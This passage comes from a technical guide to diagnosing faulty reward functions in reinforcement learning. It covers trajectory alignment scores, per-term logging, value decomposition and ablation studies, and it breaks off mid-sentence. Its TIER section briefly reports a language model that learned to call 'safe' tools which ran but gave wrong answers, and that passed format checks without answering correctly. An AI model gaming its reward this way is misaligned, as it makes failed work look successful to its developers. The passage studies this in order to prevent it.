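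A penalty this large can cause trouble early in training, because an untrained car that crashes in almost every attempt may stop driving permanently, like the agent that stopped submitting its work. To address this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive fairly well. Alternatively, the designer can start with a small crash penalty and gradually raise it to its true value. Anyone who assesses the car before the penalty reaches that value should still use the final penalty to check the order of preference.

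The warning about trial and error applies to engineers who adjust a reward whenever an agent looks erratic. They may fit the reward to one algorithm and training length, and it may then fail with others. Knox and colleagues accept such adjustments to shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward. They also accept changes to the true reward if the designer has learned from the agent's behaviour that the original idea of success was wrong.

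### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of an attempt, with its states and actions. A person compares pairs of trajectories and decides which of each pair is better, and a program compares the same pairs by their discounted returns. The coefficient is

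$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the return agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X$ counts pairs that tie only on return, and $Y$ counts pairs that tie only in the person's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is higher than the parked car's. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The four options form six pairs, and the order by return differs from the person's order in only this one, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Lowering the return of a crash below −90 would correct the order and raise the coefficient to 1.

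Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the tasks have no time limit and the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. If recordings stop early, the potential of the last state could still affect the order of the trajectories. If a coding error makes every reward zero, every pair ties on return and the coefficient is zero divided by zero, which reveals the error.

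If the trajectories all show similar behaviour, the coefficient may miss a fault that affects other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories, and collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test environment, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200.

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in a 4-by-4 grid where the agent has to find food and water. Each participant repeatedly chose between two reward functions, both with and without the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents with three algorithms to see which reward in each pair worked better. Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a plot of the rankings accompanied the coefficients. They also rated the work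 as less demanding with the coefficients. The expert ranking behind the coefficients came from the task measure, so the study did not test the effect of a human expert's mistakes. It also did not measure the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study with a harder task, in which 11 practitioners chose the weights of all eight reward terms in Lunar Lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. All participants saw the returns that their weights gave to the clips, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with these six participants' rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

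The researchers report this difference as statistically significant on a one-sided test, but its size is very uncertain. The control group's average of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20. With five participants and success rates between 0 and 1, those figures are possible only if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly worked at all. One more participant with a successful reward would have doubled the group's average. The simulator's own reward succeeded in every attempt, so participants who used the coefficient still fell short of a well-tuned reward. The coefficient also saved them little work, since participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

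### How far to trust the human preferences

Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person wants. People may also disagree with one another. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew this racing game to judge pairs of trained drivers, and the judges agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the agreement rate, minus one, so a reward that matched one judge perfectly would score about 0.57 against another's judgements. A score that low could mean that the reward has a fault, or merely that the two judges have different tastes.

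Small samples add another source of error. If a reward ranks $N$ independent pairs at random, the coefficient has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.32 for ten pairs and 0.10 for a hundred. With ten pairs, such a reward can easily score about 0.3 by chance.

Ma and colleagues found a similar limit in their racing experiment. They had a language model write reward functions and used the coefficient to choose which ones to train drivers with. The preferences came from a second model, which judged drivers from video and driving data and agreed with people 74% of the time. The researchers later tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would produce the preferred driver, and it was comfortably better than chance only with about 100 preferences. Their main experiment collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the coefficient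 had probably helped little there.

With a large sample and a consistent standard, the coefficient can expose errors that are hard to see in the code. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used 500 trajectories to compare known reward functions with rewards that a language model wrote from very detailed descriptions of them. The model's reward scored 1.00 for one traffic-control objective but only 0.21 for one objective in a simulation of insulin treatment. When the model instead used the same description to judge pairs of imagined outcomes, and a program fitted a reward to its judgements, the insulin score rose to 0.84.

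Even a perfect coefficient does not show that an agent can learn from the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that they used it to assess whether rewards were aligned, rather than whether they could train policies. In the grid with pits, both the original reward and the version with a +5 pit rank the direct route to the goal above the direct route to a pit, so both would score 1 on that comparison. But all ten agents trained with the +5 pit failed. The coefficient also depends only on the order of returns, so it is the same whether the better behaviour earns 100 points more or a thousandth of a point more, and noise could keep an agent from detecting the smaller difference for a very long time.

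### Comparison with a reference reward

An engineer who already has a trusted reward can compare the new one with it directly. In 2021, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). To calculate it, the engineer removes differences due to potential-based shaping, then measures how strongly the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions from one state to the next. The distance is 0 if the rewards match apart from shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

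EPIC compares two rewards, so it can show that a new reward is correct only by comparing it with one already known to be correct. Muslimani and colleagues point out that designers of a new task usually have no such reference. EPIC is more useful when an engineer rewrites a working reward to run faster or moves it to another simulator. A large distance between the old and new versions would then suggest a coding error before any training begins.

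For a new design, a difference from an expert's reward is weaker evidence of a fault. Ma and colleagues used a simple correlation, rather than EPIC, to compare their generated rewards with the one experts wrote for a champion-level racing agent. Similarity to the experts' reward correlated only weakly with how well the resulting drivers placed (−0.18). In three of ten runs, the generated reward produced a driver that finished higher on average than the agent trained with the experts' reward.

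## Which reward term is steering the agent?

A single faulty term among eight may make a reward fail a comparison with good behaviour. The agent learns from the total, so the return curve does not show which term is responsible. An engineer with access to the reward code can log each term separately with almost no extra work. The agent can also learn a separate value function for each term, which takes more work but shows how the terms affect its choices.

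### Logging each term

MacGlashan and colleagues had to modify the walker and their other test environments to see the reward terms separately. After such a change, the engineer should check that the log is complete. *HARBOR* (2026), a system that automates the set-up of robot training, tests whether the logged terms combine to give the environment's reward at every step. A log of only the walker's three documented terms would fail this test because the term for head movement would be missing.

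The next step is to record the mean and spread of each reward term and how often it is nonzero, first under a random policy and then during training. The numbers below are invented and describe a robot arm that should push a block onto a target in episodes that always last 200 steps.

| Term | Random policy: mean per episode (standard deviation) | Steps on which it fires | After 500 training episodes: mean (standard deviation) | Steps on which it fires |
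|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm powered on, +5 per step | 1,000 (0) | 100% | 1,000 (0) | 100% |
| Effort cost | −400 (60) | 100% | −40 (15) | 100% |
| Gripper within 10 cm of the block, +0.1 per step | 2.0 (1.5) | 10% | 0.8 (1.2) | 4% |
| Block on target, +50 once | 0 (0) | 0% | 0 (0) | 0% |
| Total | 602 | | 961 | |

The 60% rise in total reward comes entirely from the effort penalty, whose spread under the random policy was 40 times that of the bonus for approaching the block. The arm has learned to keep still, and it now spends less time near the block than it did when moving at random.

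If the agent never receives the reward for success in 1,000 random episodes, the reward's true rate is probably below 0.3% per episode, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Success may be rare under random actions, or the code may test for a condition that can never be true. If the task is to put a block on a target, placing the block there by hand and advancing the simulator by one step would show whether the code can give the reward.

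Systems in which a language model writes reward functions use similar logs. *RF-Agent* (2026) tells its model that the agent cannot optimise a term as written if the term's values hardly change during training, and that a term much larger or smaller than the others may hinder learning. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) adds each term's maximum and minimum to the log, and its instructions include rewriting or discarding flat terms and rescaling oversized ones. These are instructions to a model rather than experimental findings, and the rule about flat terms has exceptions. For example, a collision penalty stays at zero if the arm never hits anything, but the arm might start hitting things if the penalty is discarded.

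Episode length can also distort the figures. A walker that loses 0.05 points per step to an effort penalty loses 2.5 points in an episode of 50 steps and 80 points in one of 1,600. Its penalty per episode grows 32-fold as it learns to walk, although its penalty per step stays the same. The engineer should therefore log averages per step as well as totals per episode.

Logs from earlier reward designs are worth keeping. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) examined a search in which a language model proposed 128 reward functions for a simulated hand that had to close a door. The search never reused the code, term curves or error messages from 79% of them. The paper's own system keeps every record and lets the model consult it, and it raised the average success rate on ten manipulation tasks by 29.9% over the average of the competing methods. That gain comes from the whole system,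 so it does not show how much the term curves contribute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, also recommends storing the version of the reward code with each record, because a logged value is hard to interpret once the code has changed.

### Why a large term may have no effect

The largest term in the invented table is the bonus for being powered on, and it has no effect on what the arm should do. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds the same 433 points to the value of every action at the start of an episode, so it cancels out of the advantages. (If the arm could end the episode early, the bonus would encourage it not to.)

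*Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves the same point for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models. GRPO calculates the advantage of each answer in a group of answers to one question by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A reward term that has settled at a constant $C$ adds $C$ to every reward and to the average, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it does not affect the advantage.

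A log can likewise overstate the influence of a term with a large spread if the agent cannot affect that term. It can also understate a term's influence. In a 50-step attempt, the walker's penalty for falling fires on only one step (2%), but the robot may have been losing its balance for the previous twenty. The penalty should affect its choices on all of those steps, and a log of immediate rewards cannot show that.

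### A separate value for each term

Value decomposition makes the comparison by action instead of by time step. For each term, it estimates the discounted sum that will follow each action. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $m$ terms, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^m w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

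The middle step only changes the order of addition, which is allowed because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Each term can be any function of the state, however complicated, as long as the terms are added at the end. The weights stay outside the separate value functions, so the engineer can recalculate $Q$ for other weights without relearning those functions, as long as the policy stays the same.

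Here is an invented example in which a clumsy walker chooses between stepping forward and standing still. For simplicity, all the weights are 1.

| Term | $Q_i$ for stepping | $Q_i$ for standing | Standing minus stepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Fall | −12 | −2 | +10 |
| Effort | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Head movement | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | −27.5 | −22.5 | +5 |

Standing still scores highest, by 5 points, because of the penalty for falling. Head movement has the largest values in the table but does not affect the decision.

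In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed using the last column to explain an agent's choices. When a reward has many terms, they shorten the column to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the penalty for falling is enough on its own, since 10 is more than 6. A second set lists the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary, which here is the lost progress.

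### All terms must describe the same policy

The equation holds only if every $Q_i$ describes the same policy. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each part of the reward to a separate subagent, which reported its $Q$-values to a central program that chose the action with the highest sum. When the subagents learned by Sarsa, which updates each estimate using the action actually taken next, the whole agent reached the best policy. When they used ordinary Q-learning, which updates each estimate as if the next action will be the best one for that subagent's own reward, it did not.

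Juozapaitis and colleagues show how the second approach goes wrong. They tested Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which also calculates each term's value as if the agent will next take the best action for that term. The test was a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. Standing next to the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure is worth 15. After a bump into the wall, the treasure is still one step away, so its value function gives $0.99 \times 15 = 14.85$. The value function for gold adds several more points because it is calculated as if the agent will go and collect a gold bar instead. The agent can't earn both sums on any single route from that square, but their total exceeds 15, so it keeps bumping into the wall.

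Decomposed reward Q-learning first finds the next action with the highest total value across all reward terms, then uses that action to update the estimate for each term. When the estimates are stored in a table, it provably learns both the best policy and the correct value for each term. On the grid, its neural-network version and a Sarsa version both learned the best policy, and their term values were almost identical to the exact ones. However, the Sarsa values describe the policy used in training, including its random moves, rather than the policy without random moves that the engineer tests afterwards.

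An unsound decomposition can lead an engineer to blame the reward for a fault in the algorithm. In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent learned to crash, and its term values showed that it did so to avoid the penalties for fuel use, speed and tilting. A reward with excessive penalties during flight would produce the same behaviour. But agents trained with the two sound methods learned to land consistently with the same reward.

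### How SAC-D learns the values

Juozapaitis and colleagues worked with a short list of possible actions, whereas the walker has four continuous motor speeds. MacGlashan and colleagues extended the idea to actor-critic methods. Their algorithm, SAC-D, changes soft actor-critic as follows:

1. The value network has one output for each reward term and one more for the entropy bonus.
2. For each stored step, the program draws a next action $a'$ from the current policy and trains every output towards $r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')$, with the same $a'$ for all terms.
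3. The program adds the weighted outputs to obtain $Q$, and updates the policy to increase it as usual.

If an agent acts erratically and the extra output shows that most of the predicted return comes from the entropy bonus, the agent may be moving at random because its training rewards randomness.

A plain version of these steps performed significantly worse than soft actor-critic in the researchers' benchmark of eight environments, so they made two corrections. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating, and the first correction adapts this safeguard to separate reward terms. Suppose one network predicts 10 for progress and −4 for falling, a total of 6, and the other predicts 7 and 0, a total of 7. Taking the lower value for each term separately gives $7 - 4 = 3$, which is less than either network's total. SAC-D instead uses all the predictions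 from the network with the lower total, which gives 6.

The second correction, an existing method called conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), deals with terms whose errors pull the shared network weights in different directions. It gives less weight to large errors that conflict with the others. This fixed the failure on Ant, where rare episode endings had destabilised learning. With both corrections, the algorithm slightly outperformed soft actor-critic overall, though its scores varied more.

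SAC-D takes more computing time than soft actor-critic, especially with CAGrad. On the hard walker, soft actor-critic made 174 updates per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. An engineer who needs a diagnosis rather than a finished robot might try SAC-D without CAGrad first and check whether it still learns.

### Measuring a term's influence

With continuous actions there is no pair of columns to subtract. The ideal measure would compare the best action under the full reward with the best action after removing one term, but that requires training a new agent for every term. MacGlashan and colleagues replace the two best policies with a single small improvement of the current one. At the policy's chosen action $\bar a$, with step size $\lambda$, the influence of term $i$ is

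$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{\bar a} Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big\|,$$

where $Q_{\neg i}$ is the weighted sum without term $i$. Each gradient shows how to change the motor commands to raise the value fastest, and the influence is the distance between the two arrows.

Take a robot with two motors and three terms, again with invented numbers, weights of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$:

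| Term | $Q_i$ | Gradient for the two motors | Influence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 2 | (4, 3) | 0.5 | 28% |
| Fall | −30 | (−12, −5) | 1.3 | 72% |
| Upright bonus | 200 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% |

The gradients add up to (−8, −2), so the update lowers both motor commands. Without the penalty for falling, they would add up to (4, 3) and the update would raise both commands, so the penalty has reversed the direction of learning. The difference between the two sums is (−12, −5), which has a length of 13, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 1.3. The upright bonus supplies nearly all the value but has no influence on the update.

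The subtraction removes every other term, leaving $\lambda\,|w_i|\,\|\nabla_{\bar a} Q_i\|$. A term's influence therefore depends on how steeply its own value function changes with the action. The other terms matter only because they help determine the action at which the program measures this steepness.

This makes the shares easy to misread. If a reward has two terms and the policy has already found the action with the highest total value, inside the motors' range, the two terms' gradients must cancel. Each term then has a share of exactly 50%, even if one has ten times the weight of the other. An even split can therefore mean that the agent has settled on a compromise rather than that the terms matter equally. It helps to look at the gradients' directions too.

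### The penalty for falling in the hard walker

MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools to find out why agents in the hard version of the walker may stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than forward progress, but this reversed as the agents improved. At first, the value function for progress predicted almost no progress, and the agents made almost none. They concluded that the penalty was keeping the agents from exploring.

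To test this, they trained agents with a penalty weight that started at 0.01, so that a fall subtracted 1 point instead of 100, and rose gradually to 1. Over 10 trials, these agents made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant weight. From early on, progress influenced them more than the penalty did.

The experiment supports the diagnosis because the researchers changed only the suspected term. It also helps to classify the fault. The full penalty made walking hard to discover, but it does not favour standing still over competent walking, since the final reward was the same in both groups and agents with the constant weight eventually learned to walk too.

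The paper gives the weight after $t$ updates as $\tanh(0.0004\,(t - 100))$ and states that it comes close to 1 after a million updates, but the formula reaches 0.96 after 5,000. A rise that takes a million updates would need a constant about 200 times smaller than 0.0004, so anyone who copies the schedule should choose new numbers.

Influence can also explain single decisions. In one recorded test of a trained agent, the reward for progress had the most influence except on two occasions, when the penalty for falling did. The first began when the robot was about to fall into a pit and ended when it regained its balance. The second began when it met an obstacle it could not pass and continued while it stood there. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such an agent may need more exploration, if the obstacle can be passed at all.

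### A missing observation in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the same researchers compared each term's predicted value with the discounted reward that the term later produced. Most predictions were accurate, but the one for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown while the true value kept rising. This mismatch led them to discover a hidden delay before the simulator gives the reward.

Two new value functions learned from the same 2,000 recorded attempts, one with an extra input that counts the steps since the spacecraft stopped moving and one without it. On the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the extra input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.52 to 0.996. Both value functions learned from the same rewards and behaviour, so the missing observation must have caused the errors. Changing the landing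 reward in response to the poor predictions would not have addressed their cause.

An even simpler check is to compare each term's predicted value with its possible range. A penalty of at most 0.25 points per step can never have a value above 0 or, at $\gamma = 0.99$, below −25. MacGlashan and colleagues found positive predicted values for the crash penalty, which are impossible. Forcing the predictions to stay at or below zero made them easier to read but did not change how well the agent learned. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found much larger errors of this kind in their HRA agent and traced them to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that the learning targets then amplified. An impossible value in one term is easy to miss in the total, because positive and negative terms are added together.

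Both groups also found that Lunar Lander agents respond mainly to shaping rewards, such as those for low speed and for being near the landing pad. MacGlashan and colleagues observed this throughout training in 10 trials, and suggest that the agents may rely on shaping too much. The landing reward had hardly any influence at the beginning, as expected, since early attempts seldom earn it. If a shaping term meets Ng, Harada and Russell's conditions for potential-based shaping, its value is $-\Phi(s)$ for every action, so its true influence is zero. A shaping term that keeps a large influence late in training therefore either fails those conditions, and may be changing the best policy, or has an inaccurate value function.

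### Where the method stops working

The most basic requirement for splitting $Q$ into a value for each term is that the reward be a sum of those terms. When an agent favours one term, PyTorch suggests multiplying the terms instead, so that a zero in any of them makes the whole reward zero, but the separate values then no longer add up to $Q$. Logging still works, as does HARBOR's check, which accepts both products and sums.

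The engineer also needs access to the separate reward terms. If a closed program returns only a single number, the engineer can try to infer its parts. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao et al., 2019) proposes a method for this, and notes that earlier attempts without prior knowledge of the environment had lowered the agent's performance. The inferred parts may not match the terms the designer wrote.

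A more serious limit for judging weights is that the values describe only the current policy. In the table for the clumsy walker, stepping forward becomes as good as standing still if the fall penalty's weight drops to 0.5, but that is not necessarily the right weight. The −12 for stepping reflects how often this robot falls now. After more practice it might be −3, which would make stepping the better choice at the full weight. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights in the equation does not predict how an agent would behave after further training with the new weights.

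The values are also estimates, and they are least accurate early in training, when an engineer wants to explain erratic behaviour. In the first updates, they reflect the network's random starting weights more than the reward. A sensible precaution is to compare each term's predictions with its actual returns, as in Lunar Lander, and to ignore the influence of any term whose predictions are poor.

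PPO and similar algorithms do not learn $Q$, so the influence measure does not apply to them directly. The engineer can use advantages instead, because they add up in the same way as values. This means training a separate baseline for each term and recording the size of that term's advantages, which is zero for a term that the agent receives whatever it does. *ORPG* (2026), which trains language models to be both useful and harmless, logs such a figure for each objective. Late in training, the typical size of the usefulness advantage was 0.89 with the full method and 0.52 without its two main components. The full method also achieved a higher usefulness reward.

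The engineer can also measure the values by simulation. They reset the simulator to a chosen state, force one action, let the policy continue, and add up each term's discounted rewards over many repetitions. Doing the same for a second action gives the difference between the two actions for each term. This method works with any learning algorithm and needs no value network, but it is too slow to use at every step.

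### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated part of this simulation approach in *TalkToAgent*. Their system uses a language model to split the reward code into terms and rewrite it to return them separately. It then simulates what the agent will do next and plots the expected rewards by term and over time. They applied it to a trained controller that pumps water between four connected tanks and must keep two of them at set levels. The plots showed that the controller first corrected the level in one tank and only later reduced the error in both. They tested tool selection most thoroughly, and the system chose the right tool for a user's question about 97% of the time. They judged the explanations only by inspection, so an engineer should still check that the rewritten terms add up to the original reward.

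*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) likewise splits each term's value by the step at which the agent is expected to receive it. For an agent that stands still, this could show whether a predicted fall is one step away or a hundred steps later.

With a complex robot, a value function may link a reward term to an unrelated motor just because the two varied together in the data. *SLAC* (2025), which trains real robots, reduces this risk by using random movements to identify which parts of the action affect each reward term. Each term's value function then receives only those parts of the action. For example, the value of a navigation reward depends on the movement of the robot's base but not its arm.

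*Strategy Masking* (2025) changes behaviour by multiplying each of the separate values by an adjustable weight when the agent chooses an action, either during training or afterwards. As a diagnostic, an engineer could set the suspected term's weight to zero in a trained agent and see how its behaviour changes. This would show how much the agent's current choices depend on that term, but not what the agent would have learned without it.

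Learning separate values may itself change how well an agent performs. To measure that effect, *VaDar* (2026) compares its agent, which learns task and safety values separately, with one trained on the sum of the same two signals. Both agents use the same learning algorithm, network sizes and amount of training. An engineer who switches to value decomposition to investigate a failing agent needs a similar comparison, because the agent may start to learn as a result of the new training method even though its reward is still faulty.

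## How is a suspected reward term confirmed and corrected?

To find out what an agent would have learned without a suspected reward term, an engineer has to retrain the agent without that term and keep everything else the same. This experiment, called an ablation, takes many training runs, so it makes sense only after quicker checks have narrowed down the suspected terms.

### Budget, measure and seeds

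The agent needs to train for the same number of time steps under both rewards, rather than the same number of episodes. A thousand episodes contain 50,000 time steps if a walking robot always falls after 50 time steps, but 1.6 million if it always stays up until time runs out. With a fixed number of episodes, the steadier robot would get 32 times as much training.

The engineer should compare agents trained under the original and changed rewards on a task measure, such as the distance a walker covers, because returns from different rewards are not comparable. Deleting the walker's effort penalty, for example, raises its return even if it moves exactly as before. The engineer should also decide in advance when to take the measurement, since picking each run's best checkpoint favours the reward whose results fluctuate more.

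Using the same seeds for both rewards allows the runs to be compared in pairs, one pair per seed. The figures below are invented and give the share of the track that a walker covers.

| Seed | Full reward | Without the fall penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 48% | 26 |
| 2 | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| 3 | 18% | 50% | 32 |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 25 |
| 5 | 29% | 49% | 20 |

The mean gain is 25 percentage points. If the engineer treats the runs as two independent groups, the 95% confidence interval is 25 ± 12. Using the five differences narrows it to 25 ± 6. The variance of a difference between results $A$ and $B$ is

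$$\mathrm{Var}(B-A) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

so pairing helps only if the correlation $\rho$ is positive. It is 0.87 in the table, but Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between walkers that shared their initial weights and early experience. Pairing is more likely to help when the seed also fixes something that makes the task easier or harder, such as the terrain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods of writing rewards, pairs results by both task and seed when it tests ways of dividing a budget of 80 candidate rewards. Averaged over ten tasks, the differences in success rate were at most 0.03, which variation between tasks could easily have hidden in an unpaired comparison.

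### Removing a term also changes the reward's scale

Suppose one action is worth 1 point more than another, and the suspected term accounts for 0.8 of that point. Removing the term leaves a difference of 0.2. Both rewards favour the same action, but an agent that also earns a bonus for entropy may behave quite differently under them. With an entropy weight of $\alpha$, the best policy under soft actor-critic's objective chooses the better of two actions with probability

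$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta Q/\alpha}},$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the difference in value. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the probability is 99.3% with the full reward and 73.1% without the term. The agent now picks the worse action 27% of the time, and an engineer might conclude that the missing term had been teaching it the task. Multiplying the remaining reward by five brings the probability back to 99.3%.

Some programs adjust $\alpha$ during training until entropy reaches a target. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) used a version of soft actor-critic that does this. The adjustment should eventually compensate for a smaller reward, but the starting value of $\alpha$ still affects early behaviour.

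With a plain policy gradient, the reward's scale also changes the effective learning rate. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides gradients by their recent size, which cancels most of this effect, but it does not restore the balance between reward and entropy.

Two extra versions of the reward separate the effect of the term from the effect of scale:

| Version trained | What a difference from the full reward measures |
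|---|---|
| Suspected term removed, the rest unchanged | The term and the scale together |
| Suspected term removed, the rest multiplied by 5 | The term, at roughly the original scale |
| All terms kept and divided by 5 | The scale alone |

The factor of 5 is specific to this example. An engineer can choose a factor for a real reward by scoring the same recorded episodes with and without the term, then dividing the standard deviation of returns with the term by the standard deviation without it.

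Advantage normalisation makes most of this unnecessary. In GRPO, for example, multiplying every reward by the same number also multiplies the standard deviation used to normalise them, so the advantages hardly change. The exception is a group whose rewards are almost equal, because the program adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. An entropy bonus keeps its relative weight if it is added to the loss separately, but rescaling the reward still shifts the balance between them if the bonus is added to the reward first. Normalising the advantages doesn't affect the value network's loss, which still changes with the scale of the reward.

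When advantages are normalised, removing a suspected term can also strengthen the terms that remain. Suppose two independent terms have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A typical difference in the smaller term contributes about 0.1 to the normalised advantage while the larger term is present, and 1 after the larger term is removed. If the agent then learns faster, the reason may be that the smaller term has more influence, and not that the larger term encouraged harmful behaviour.

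### TIER: removing terms from a tool-use reward

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, controlled for scale in this way when they tested a reward for language models that use software tools. To find the weather at the destination of someone's next flight, for example, a model has to look up the flight, extract the destination and pass it to a weather tool. The reward has four terms:

- Format: 1 point if a program can read the sequence of tool calls.
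- Parsing: up to 3 points for valid tool names, parameters and data types, with partial credit for parameters and types.
- Execution: 1 point if every call runs.
- Answer: 5 points if the final answer is correct.

The program divides the total by 10, so the maximum is 1. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed a term, they redistributed its weight among the others and kept the maximum at 1. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with the same optimiser, settings and number of attempts each time. They then tested it on 766 questions with tools it had not seen in training, and measured task performance by the share of correct answers.

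| Terms in the reward | All questions | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Format, answer and execution | 63.6% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Format, answer and parsing | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| All four | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 90% |

The overall scores look respectable because most of the questions are easy. The percentages are consistent with a test set that has 480 one-step questions but only about ten each at five and six steps. The jump from 0% to 90% on the longest tasks is therefore based on about twenty questions, although a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The results for two and three steps are stronger evidence because together they cover roughly 170 questions.

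Adding the execution term without the parsing term lowered overall accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues read the training records at 100-step intervals and found that the model had learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran but gave the wrong answer. The arithmetic shows why training favoured this behaviour. The right-hand column assumes that the removed weight was redistributed proportionally, which makes the maximum 7 points instead of 10.

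| Attempt | All four terms | Without parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool with many mistakes, does not run | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Right tool with one wrong parameter, does not run | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Wrong tool, runs without error | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The parsing term increases the reward for each correction. Without it, correcting a mistake adds no reward until the whole sequence runs, whereas switching to a safe tool doubles the reward immediately. Under the full reward, a safe tool still brings more reward than a call that narrowly fails, so the incentive to switch remains, but the model can improve at the harder calls until they start to produce correct answers.

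Kulkarni and colleagues report that training with the partial rewards was stable but levelled off too low, and conclude that the model had learned all it could from the information available. Someone looking for erratic curves would have found nothing wrong with these runs. But the published curves are heavily smoothed, and elsewhere the paper describes the reward based only on format and answer as noisy.

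The experiment never removed the format or answer term, so it does not fully support the paper's claim that all four terms are necessary. Separately, when the answer term had a lower weight, the model satisfied the other checks without answering correctly.

### Interactions that single removals miss

Removing the parsing term from TIER's full reward lowers overall accuracy by 35 percentage points, and removing the execution term lowers it by 27. Removing both lowers it by 32 points, much less than the 62-point sum of the separate drops, because each term improves accuracy mainly when the other is present. Adding the parsing term raises accuracy by 35 points if the execution term is present but by only 5 if it is absent.

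Removing one term at a time can also miss a harmful one. Suppose that stepping forward, compared with standing still, gains a clumsy walker 6 points for progress but loses it 8 points through the risk of a fall and 7 through effort. The total is −9, so the walker stands still. Without the fall penalty the total is −1, and without the effort penalty it is −2, so the walker stands still in both cases. An engineer who removed one penalty at a time would conclude that neither was at fault. With both penalties removed, the total is +6 and the walker steps forward.

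Testing every combination of reward terms soon takes too many runs. Eight terms have 256 combinations, which require 1,280 runs with five seeds each. Testing only the full reward, all single removals and all removals of two terms requires 37 versions and 185 runs. If the engineer has already measured each term's influence, pairs of terms that push the agent in the same direction are a sensible place to start.

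### Introducing a term gradually

A term that prevents learning may still describe something the designer wants, such as smooth movement. Training can begin with a small weight on that term and raise it later, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with the walker's penalty for falling. Freitag and colleagues tested a general form of this method on 12 simulated control tasks, four robot-arm tasks and a mobile robot. They divided each reward into a task part and a behaviour part, which penalised things like large or jerky movements:

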